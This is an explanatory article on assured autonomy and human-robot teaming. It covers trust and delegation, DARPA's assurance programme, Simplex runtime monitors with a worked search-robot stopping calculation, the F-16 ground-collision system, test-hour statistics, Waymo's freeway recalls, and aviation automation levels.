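# Assured autonomy and AI teammates: trust and delegation in human-robot teams

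## What assured autonomy and a machine teammate mean

Assured autonomy is the attempt to provide evidence that a machine acting without direct human control will behave safely. Human-robot teaming is the design of such a machine as a partner that shares work with people. The machine can be a physical robot, such as a rescue robot, or only software. Both subjects concern whether to let a machine act and how closely to watch it.

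In a hypothetical example, smoke fills a small office building, and people may still be inside. A wheeled search robot goes in ahead of two firefighters. It picks its own route, checks each room with a thermal camera and reports whether the room is empty or occupied. One firefighter, the operator, stands at the entrance with a tablet and can redirect or stop the robot. The other, the searcher, goes inside and must decide whether to skip rooms the robot has reported as empty. Someone may die if the searcher skips an occupied room, but searching an empty room again uses up minutes of air. *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop*, by Laird, Ranganath and Gershman, describes a larger version of this scene, in which drones look for survivors, other machines shift rubble and robotic medics treat the wounded.

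### Autonomy and automation

The word "autonomy" has two everyday senses, and a machine can have one without the other. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) separates self-sufficiency, how far a machine operates without outside help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A Roomba vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient for cleaning a room because it can do the job unaided. The Mars Rover had little self-directedness because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. The search robot is self-sufficient if it can get round the building with nobody steering. The operator can take away its self-directedness with one order, "upstairs first", without making it less self-sufficient.

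Both properties depend on the machine, its task and its situation. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the cars in the Urban Challenge, a driverless-vehicle contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers built the cars to finish a course by themselves, and the cars counted as fully autonomous there, but they might have been far from autonomous on a trip to buy groceries. Almost any machine is autonomous if its task is narrow enough, so nobody can say how autonomous the search robot is without naming the building and the job.

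Automation is the older and broader term. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which also covers nearly every autonomous machine. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy more narrowly. Under its definition, quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorised entity that may act within set boundaries. Systems that follow prescriptive rules and cannot deviate from them are automated, not autonomous. For example, a sprinkler that opens at a fixed temperature is automated, while a robot that chooses between two corridors based on the heat it measures is autonomous.

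The line between automated and autonomous systems blurs in practice, since a system that follows enough rules can appear to make choices. The distinction still affects how widely research findings apply. In *Trusted Partners*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) observe that much of the research on trust in machines concerns automated systems or traditional expert systems, and less of it concerns autonomous ones. Findings about autopilots may therefore not apply to search robots, and applying them requires justification.

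### Assurance, trust, reliance and delegation

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably under stated conditions. For the search robot, the evidence might be a record of trials in smoke, and the conditions would be the temperatures, floors and building types the trials covered.

Assurance in the engineering sense needs a justification, but some researchers use the word differently. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of a machine that affects a user's trust, upwards or downwards. For example, if the operator's tablet shows the robot's estimated chance of completing the search, that display is an assurance in Israelsen's sense because it affects the operator's trust, even if the estimate is worthless.

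Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when something is at stake. Israelsen defines it almost the same way, using the example of an operator who is willing to rely on an unmanned ground vehicle carrying a valuable payload. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude comes a step before willingness, because it shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In both definitions, trust is a state of the person, who must have something to lose.

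Reliance is what the person then does, as when the searcher walks past a room that the robot has reported as empty. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. A searcher low on air may skip the room despite doubting the robot's report. Inferring trust from behaviour alone would lead to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

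Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority over how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the transfer of responsibility and accountability, along with clear boundaries and intent, and normally reserves the term for tasks too complex for a simple subroutine. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts more emphasis on what the delegating person, or principal, keeps. The principal transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act, but retains the authority recorded in the mandate. A search robot can therefore fail either by searching badly within its orders or by going where they did not allow. On this account, a robot that finds a survivor in a wing it had no permission to enter has still exceeded its authority.

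### Where "assured autonomy" comes from

The phrase "assured autonomy" became common through US defence research. In June 2016 the Defense Science Board concluded that trust was central to any wider military use of autonomy. It said designers must build systems that operate in a trustworthy way on their intended missions. They must also ensure that people can tell, after deployment, whether a system is working reliably and within its "envelope of competence", and can act if it is not.

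DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy research programme on 16 August 2017, citing the board's study as background (DARPA, 2017). The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that existing safety standards mainly addressed systems with a human in the loop, and that existing methods assumed a system would stop learning once deployed. A machine that keeps learning can come to behave differently from the version engineers tested.

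One proposal, to accept an autonomous vehicle once its accident rate matches that of the human-operated vehicle it replaces, would require enormous mileage because serious accidents are rare. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing, cites a RAND Corporation estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA judged that it gave very little confidence about improbable events with severe consequences. DARPA's programme aimed instead at "continual assurance", which SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy* explains as assurance that engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor and update during operation as the system and its surroundings change.

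Johns Hopkins University took up the phrase on a broader footing. By October 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation's AI and Autonomous Systems*, the university had committed $30 million to an Institute for Assured Autonomy, which its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and its Whiting School of Engineering run together. LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021), in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, set out three pillars:

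- technology that is safe, reliable and secure against attack;
- an "ecosystem" in which autonomous machines fit in with people and with older equipment;
- policy and governance that keep the machines ethical and beneficial.

The first ten projects shared $6.5 million over two years, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021). They ranged from traffic management for low-flying drones to indoor robots that respect social as well as physical boundaries. A definition this wide includes goals that are hard to test. Trials can support the claim that a robot avoids walls, but it is much harder to specify a trial that would show a robot is good for society.

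*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest statement of the field's aims. The Computing Community Consortium, which brings computing researchers together to set research priorities, published it in October 2020. The report presents thirteen findings from three workshops held between October 2019 and July 2020, to which more than 100 researchers contributed (CRA, *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released*, 2020). The findings are judgements that specialists agreed on and are not based on new experiments.

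The most consequential finding is that assurance depends on context and is never permanently settled. An assurance argument holds only for the environment, assumptions, faults and threats that its makers considered. Trials of the search robot on dry concrete are weak evidence of how it will perform on soaked carpet. Several other findings explain why this limitation is especially serious for autonomous machines. These machines work in open environments, which change abruptly and may contain adversaries, and they inherit weaknesses from long supply chains and open-source software. They are also more complex than the systems for which established assurance methods exist. Topcu and colleagues therefore call for a "major re-think", in which engineers verify a design provisionally and keep rechecking its assumptions after release.

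Another finding is that assured autonomy should be human-centred, with machines that amplify and empower people. Topcu and colleagues add that the best team of people and machines should outperform both the best human and the best machine, though this is an ambition rather than a reported result. The remaining findings, on society and institutions, are that autonomy will affect different groups unevenly and that progress needs better benchmarks, cooperation across disciplines, closer ties between researchers, industry and regulators, new kinds of training and a national research strategy.

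Topcu and colleagues overstate their opening finding, that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance". Their explanation claims only that a lack of assurance could cancel the benefits. They also describe a circular problem, in which nobody can deploy these systems at scale without proper assurance, but completing the assurance requires deployment at scale. If so, some machines must be deployed on incomplete evidence, and the useful question is how much evidence is enough for each job. Topcu and colleagues suggest that regulators could break the circle by taking calculated risks.

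### What "teammate" adds to "tool"

The US Defense Department's Basic Research Office sponsored the workshop that Laird and colleagues chaired in Arlington, Virginia, on 16 and 17 July 2019. It brought together 21 researchers from artificial intelligence, robotics, psychology and neuroscience. They judged that the intelligent machines of the day were "essentially tools, not teammates" and demanded a user's undivided attention. In one of their examples, a user asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for a good song, and Siri replied that it could not find "A Good Song" in the user's music.

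In the workshop's framework, each team member has a representation of itself, its teammate, and the team's shared goals and plans. It follows that a teammate should tell the others when it cannot finish a task, and also when it finishes early and is free to help. It should keep track of what they are doing so that it can help without being asked, and behave predictably enough for them to time their own actions around it.

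In the burning building, a robot used as a tool streams video and waits for the operator to steer. A machine teammate would detect that the searcher had turned back two rooms short of the end of a corridor, change its route to cover those rooms and tell the operator. It could do this without an order because it would have a model of the searcher's plan to compare with the searcher's movements.

Laird and colleagues acknowledge that a machine teammate can add work if a person must continually check on it. They do not ask for a humanlike machine, since people already team up effectively with dogs and horses. Some researchers reject the word "teammate" for machines altogether.

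The participants also expected simple natural-language communication, and simple planning and reasoning in controlled conditions, within 5 to 10 years (by 2024 to 2029). Within 10 to 20 years (by 2029 to 2039), they expected machines to anticipate a teammate's capabilities and intentions and to apply what they had learned to entirely new situations. General language understanding was then beyond the state of the art, and they thought it would remain an open research problem for the foreseeable future.

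Language came much faster than that, and AI systems in everyday use now hold open-ended conversations and take instructions in ordinary words. People also let AI systems act. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) treats it as ordinary engineering delegation when software agents change the settings of a computing job, update the record of a security incident or restart a service. Johns Hopkins APL reported in June 2024 that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, had flown in an F-16 fighter piloted by AI.

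These cases are strong evidence that people now delegate consequential actions to machines, but weaker evidence of teamwork as the workshop conceived it. An agent can restart a service within its permissions, or fly an aircraft well, without any model of what a colleague intends to do next.

### Evidence about a machine, trust in a person

Assurance is evidence about a machine, while trust is a state of a person, so either can exist without the other. Konaev and colleagues quote a 2017 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation: "trust is not an innate trait of the system."

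Lee and See describe cases of unwarranted trust in machines. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills did the opposite, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of the benefit. The mills are a less direct example for assured autonomy, because a controller can be useful without documented evidence of safety, but they do show that people may reject a capable machine.

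Both failures can happen with the same search robot. Suppose trials show that it rarely misses anyone in light smoke. The fire department files the results, but the firefighter searching with the robot never sees them and rechecks every room. The robot has assurance but not the firefighter's trust, so it saves no time. A second crew likes how smoothly the robot moves and skips every room it reports as empty, in smoke far thicker than any in the trials. This crew has trust without assurance, and someone may die in a room it skipped. More trials in light smoke wouldn't solve either problem. The firefighter needs the existing results in a usable form, and the second crew needs to know which conditions the trials covered.

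Research has focused more on the machine than on people's trust in it. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly study trust in human-machine teams. Most try to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and reliability. That work succeeds only if a better machine also leads people to match their trust to what it can actually do, which is called trust calibration. Assured autonomy and human-robot teaming share the question of how evidence about a machine reaches the people who depend on it, and whether that evidence changes what they do.

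## How the safety of an autonomous system is assured

Engineers assure an autonomous system in four steps. They specify the conditions in which it will operate and what it must never do there. They verify its components before release and monitor them in operation. Finally, they present the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links it to a safety claim. Neural networks and other learned components are much harder to verify before release than ordinary software, so engineers must rely more on monitoring.

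### Operating conditions and requirements

The search robot's operating conditions might be office buildings with level floors, where it can brake at 2 m/s², and people who move no faster than 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. The robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s. A safety requirement states what must hold whenever these conditions are met, such as that the robot must stop before it touches anyone. "Avoid people" would be too vague, because no trial could show that the robot had met it.

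Requirements often come from a hazard analysis. In one method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts examine how each command in a system could cause harm if it were given wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies the method to a neural-network autopilot. For the search robot, hazards include failing to stop when someone walks towards it and, less obviously, stopping in the only doorway out of a burning room.

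Researchers have closely studied one real case, an aircraft that taxis by camera. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline, in metres, and the angle at which it is pointing. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. Here too a requirement can be a number, such as the greatest permitted distance from the centreline.

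### Why learned components break the older method

According to the aircraft systems maker Collins Aerospace, civil aviation certification is based on the idea that engineers completely specify a component's correct behaviour and verify it before the aircraft operates. Under DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace code to written requirements and check that their tests exercise all the code. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is a concern because it might do something nobody intended.

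Checking that tests run every line of code and that the code traces back to requirements reveals little about a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training data instead of written rules. The taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) passes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels through about 100 layers, with more than two million adjustable numbers. The program repeats the same arithmetic, so a single test image runs almost every line of it, and none of the two million numbers corresponds to a requirement. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes that engineers cannot rely on coverage tests to rule out unintended behaviour, and cannot yet rely on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software. Testing every input is impractical because, with 256 brightness levels for each colour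 in each pixel, the number of possible images has more than 520,000 digits.

The older method also assumes that a system stops learning once deployed, and this weakness led DARPA to "continual assurance". Engineers could stop the search robot's person detector from learning after release, but they would still have to monitor it in operation because furniture, smoke and firefighters' clothing would keep changing.

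### What DARPA's teams built

In the first phase of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, research teams spent 18 months building assurance tools and then tried them on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) reports how researchers used a toolkit named VerifAI to find faults in Boeing's camera-guided taxiing system before release. They described runway scenes in Scenic, a programming language that attaches probabilities to the features of a scene. VerifAI drew scenes from the description, ran them in the X-Plane flight simulator and searched for cases in which the plane failed to track the centreline. The researchers then used the results to retrain the system's neural network,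 which eliminated several failure cases and improved overall performance. Such a search can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain.

A proof covers every case, but only within a model simple enough to analyse. To make the problem manageable, *Assumption Generation* analyses the controller and a simplified model of the aircraft separately from the 24-layer network, and works out what must be true of the network's estimates for the plane to stay safe. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues worked on a network that approximates ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their test problems include the aircraft's motion as well as the network, which makes verification harder because each output alters the flight path and therefore the next input.

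The teams working with Boeing added monitors that run during operation, including an "eyes-closed" safety kernel that detects abnormal input and picks a safe response. In live trials on a small aircraft, the system detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it. When the camera feed was obscured or noisy, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace and its partners simulated a defect in a learned component and showed a monitor intervening to keep the aircraft safe.

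On land, HRL Laboratories equipped a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, with learned components whose mathematical models had computer-checked safety proofs. A monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the model, because the proofs apply to the vehicle only while it behaves like the model. At sea, teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor without a prior map. DARPA said the learned component significantly cut the time and energy the mission needed.

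DARPA did not quantify these gains or report the number of trials, false alarms or missed obstacles. The demonstrations show that the methods can run on real machines, but not how often they work. Neema, the programme's manager, said the tools still needed to cover more hazards and cope better with changing environments before anyone could deploy them.

### The Simplex design

A monitor that detects danger needs something safe to switch to. The Simplex architecture supplies it. Researchers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts, and it has three components:

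- an advanced controller, which performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety;
- a simple safe controller, which engineers can verify;
- a monitor, with a rule for switching between the two controllers.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching rule precisely. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. An admissible state is recoverable if the safe controller can start from it and keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable because machines have inertia. A robot moving at full speed toward a person 10 cm away has not hit them yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the safe controller while the state is still recoverable. Under a common rule, the monitor shrinks the recoverable region by a margin equal to the fastest rate at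 which the state can change multiplied by the time between checks, and switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller region.

In the search robot, the advanced controller might be a neural network that plans routes, while the safe controller only brakes. Suppose 0.2 seconds pass between a sensor reading and the moment the brakes take hold, and a person is walking straight at the robot:

- The robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m during the delay and 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 m while braking, or about 0.86 m in all.
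- Stopping takes 0.2 + 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.95 seconds.
- The person covers 1.6 × 0.95 = 1.52 m in that time.
- The robot must start to stop when the gap is about 0.86 + 1.52 = 2.4 m.

If the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, the gap can shrink by another 0.31 m between checks, so the threshold should be about 2.7 m.

This guarantee does not depend on the advanced controller. Even if the neural network drives straight at the searcher, the robot will stop in time. Engineers only have to show that the brakes perform as stated, the switch works and the monitor measures distance correctly. Distance measurement is the weak point in smoke. If the monitor relies on a learned person detector, the guarantee again depends on a component that is hard to verify. A monitor that brakes for any nearby object avoids this problem, but it also stops the robot near harmless objects such as chairs.

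Caution reduces performance in other ways. A robot that brakes at 2.7 m will stop whenever it meets the searcher in a corridor. Slowing down near people helps a great deal, since the same calculation gives a stopping gap of less than 0.9 m at 0.5 m/s. The monitor can also hand control back once the system is safe and stable, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). It should do so at a larger gap than the one that triggered the stop, or the robot will jerk between driving and braking. Researchers are still looking for rules that are both safe and permissive. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that rules that take little computation become conservative when the mathematical certificates behind them are restrictive.

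Stopping is a simple fallback to verify, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to verify the safe controller in advance. Their system checks each proposed backup plan during operation. If a new plan fails, the system falls back on the last one that passed. They proved the architecture safe and applied it to groups of F-16 fighters controlled by neural networks. The aircraft avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Another approach uses a filter to correct an unsafe command instead of replacing the controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a filter for the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

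### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force already uses the Simplex pattern in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which monitors an F-16's position relative to the ground and takes control when a crash is imminent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the safe controller as a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller. Simplex works well here because it requires no proof about the advanced controller, and nobody could supply one for a pilot.

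*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classifies Auto GCAS as run-time assurance and, arguably, as a successful example of people teaming with an autonomous system. It also notes that the system contains no machine learning. The system's record is therefore good evidence for monitors with a fixed fallback, but it provides none about those that depend on learned perception.

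The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a strong record. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Popular Science reported two incidents over Nevada in 2020 in which pilots blacked out under high g-forces and the system engaged, at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft.

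Developers had been working on the system since at least 1983, and it at first met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that took control too early would interfere with their flying, so the switching rule must trigger late. ASASI attributes the growth of trust to extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, a transparent design and repeated revision. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the system's development and the views of its engineers. They credited its success partly to close alignment between engineers and test pilots, and judged that its design and testing promoted trust calibration.

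Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots about how they had formed their opinions of Auto-GCAS, including its transparency, its effect on their flying and the stories they had heard about it. Interviews can identify what pilots consider important, but they cannot separate the effect of a transparent design from that of hearing that the system had saved a colleague. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that the system may make pilots complacent.

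### How much testing would be enough

Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−pT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−pT) equal to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 ÷ p, or about 3/p hours.

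To show that the search robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, the fire department would need to run it for 30,000 hours without one, or almost three and a half years continuously. A hundred robots could complete the test in 300 hours each. But aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, which would require three billion hours of testing, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. If p is the target failure rate per hour, one failure during the test raises the required hours from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

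Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that test conditions resemble those in service and that the machine stays the same throughout. Strictly, the count of test hours should restart after any software update that changes the machine's behaviour.

### Waymo's mileage and its freeway suspension

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has enough vehicles to gather far more evidence than a single robot could. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent less frequent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

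An outside analysis, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached similar results on injuries. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Crashes that a person would normally report to the police were 68 per cent less frequent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. The institute had to use Waymo's own mileage figures and judge which minor incidents a person would have reported. Even so, the agreement on injuries is strong evidence that these cars are safer than the average human driver on the city streets they serve.

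Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them, and it has not driven enough anywhere to test for a difference in deaths. In more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona from early April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles and updated their software (Carrier Management, 2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives two possible causes: the cars prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or they failed to recognise the construction zone.

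*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents after the update, between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, but a few days later three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get round a highway patrol traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

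The suspension does not contradict the crash figures, which cover surface streets. Even a freeway crash rate would not count a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. The incidents show that a good record on city streets is weak evidence about freeways, and that two software updates failed to remove a known fault. They do not show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways, since that would require knowing how often people drive into closed lanes.

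### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

Before releasing a version of its driving system, Waymo bases its claim that the system is safe enough on a safety case rather than crash statistics. The safety case explains the system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the results, with the aim of showing an "absence of unreasonable risk". After release, crash data serve as a check on that judgement.

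An assurance case starts from a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each has evidence behind it. For the search robot, the main claim might be that it will always have stopped before it touches a person. Part of the case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes at 2 m/s² or better | Braking trials on each type of floor | A floor with less grip |
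| The monitor detects a person at 2.7 m | Sensor trials in smoke | Thicker smoke than in the trials |
| The monitor always switches in time | A proof of the switching rule and tests with deliberate faults | A fault that also disables the brakes |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Observation of fire drills | A person who runs |

When the argument is set out this way, engineers can see what to recheck after a change. If the department fits new tyres, the braking claim needs new trials, but the sensor trials remain valid. Collins Aerospace and its partners worked on cases that a computer can check, covering design and operation. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) tries to quantify the assurance of a learned component, using a taxiing network as an example. Software can confirm that every claim has some support, but a person still has to judge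 whether the braking trials were realistic and whether the main claim was the right one to make.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a requirement holds in a model under stated assumptions, but the requirement itself may be wrong. Suppose a robot must have stopped before it touches anyone. If it stops in the only doorway out of a burning room, it meets this requirement but traps the person it stopped for. Further verification would only confirm that the robot follows the rule. The remedy is to add a requirement to keep exits clear and decide which requirement takes priority when the two conflict. Waymo's June recall involved a similar conflict, between avoiding other hazards and staying out of construction zones.

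Conditions can also differ from those in the model. If sprinklers have soaked the carpet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs a gap of about 4.1 m. If it starts braking at 2.7 m, it will still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when it meets the person. The proof remains correct, but its assumption about braking no longer holds. A second monitor could measure the robot's grip each time it brakes and lower its top speed on slippery floors, but this kind of monitoring covers only the assumptions that someone has identified and written down.

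Human behavior is especially hard to specify. One of the two recalls that Waymo filed in November 2026, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Police sometimes need drivers to follow an officer instead of the posted rules (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*), so a system that obeys every light and sign can still do the wrong thing.

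### Verifying a pilot and a co-pilot together

When a person is part of the system, engineers can include the person in the model. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes how a NASA-sponsored project at Collins Aerospace did this for a human pilot and an autonomous co-pilot.

The researchers first modelled the roles of both pilots in AADL, a language for describing the structure of a system. Each member of the team has a contract that specifies how it will behave as long as its inputs meet certain conditions. The researchers used AGREE, an assume-guarantee reasoning tool, to check whether the contracts together imply that the whole team is safe. They used another tool, AMASE, to examine what happens when a member breaks its contract, for example when the pilot responds late. Finally, they translated the co-pilot's actual program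 so that a model checker, which searches all the states a system can reach, could check the program against its requirements.

They applied the framework to an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing, and ran the co-pilot in a simulated AW609 tilt-rotor aircraft. They also let the co-pilot learn how early a particular pilot liked to be warned about a doubtful sensor, and proved that the resulting system still met every requirement. This shows that a system that learns can still be proved to meet its requirements, at least in some cases. But the co-pilot learned only one preference, which is far easier to analyse than a network with two million adjustable numbers.

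For the search robot, the operator's contract might be to answer any alarm within five seconds. AGREE could show that the team is safe if the operator does so, and AMASE could show what happens if the operator takes ten. People often fail to take over in time from a machine that has been working well. Neither tool can establish how quickly a tired operator on a noisy street will answer, so that has to be measured in experiments with people.

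### How Europe's aviation regulator classes human-AI teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they share authority with people. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, in which, in EASA's words, systems "automatically take decisions under human oversight". Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists two sublevels, cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation the machine helps a person reach that person's goal, while in collaboration the two work towards a shared goal. At Level 3A the machine decides and a person can override it, and at Level 3B no person is involved.

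A search robot that checks the rooms its operator assigns would fit Level 2A. If it revised the search plan with the firefighters as the fire spread, it would be closer to Level 2B.

EASA's newest text, the proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence, was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) says it extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA published a narrower, formal rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that this proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second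 proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

These levels describe who decides and don't measure a system's safety, but they do affect what a developer has to show. Because a Level 2 system depends on human oversight, the developer needs evidence about the software and evidence that people can oversee it in practice.

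## How people delegate tasks and authority to machines

EASA's levels are a recent example of an older practice, ranking systems by how much of a decision they leave to a person. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does the job. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person time to stop the action. At level 7, it acts and must then report what it did. At level 10, it acts on its own judgement and need not report.

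Neighbouring levels can differ a great deal in practice. Suppose the search robot proposes to enter a smoky room while its operator is busy on the radio. At level 5 the robot waits at the door until the operator answers, and at level 6 it goes in.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They gave each stage its own level of automation, because a single number cannot describe a machine that does one part of a job alone and another part only on request. A search robot might aim its thermal camera and judge whether a room is empty without any help, but only suggest which room to search next. The model was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned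 that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, once the robot judges whether rooms are empty, the operator has to judge the robot's reports.

### Who may change the level

The level of automation can change during a mission. In adaptive automation the machine changes it, and in adaptable automation the person does. An adaptive search robot might start choosing rooms by itself when the operator stops responding, whereas an adaptable one would wait for the operator to press a button that lets it choose.

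An adaptive system needs a trigger, and the National Academies list several that researchers have tried: fixed time intervals, critical events, a drop in the person's performance, physiological measurements and predictions from a model of the person. They count the F-16's ground-collision system as adaptive because it takes control when a crash is imminent. In various experiments, alternating between manual and automatic control reduced workload, kept people more engaged while they were in control and helped them retain their skills. Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected how well people understood the situation, while the share of time spent under automatic control mainly affected their workload.

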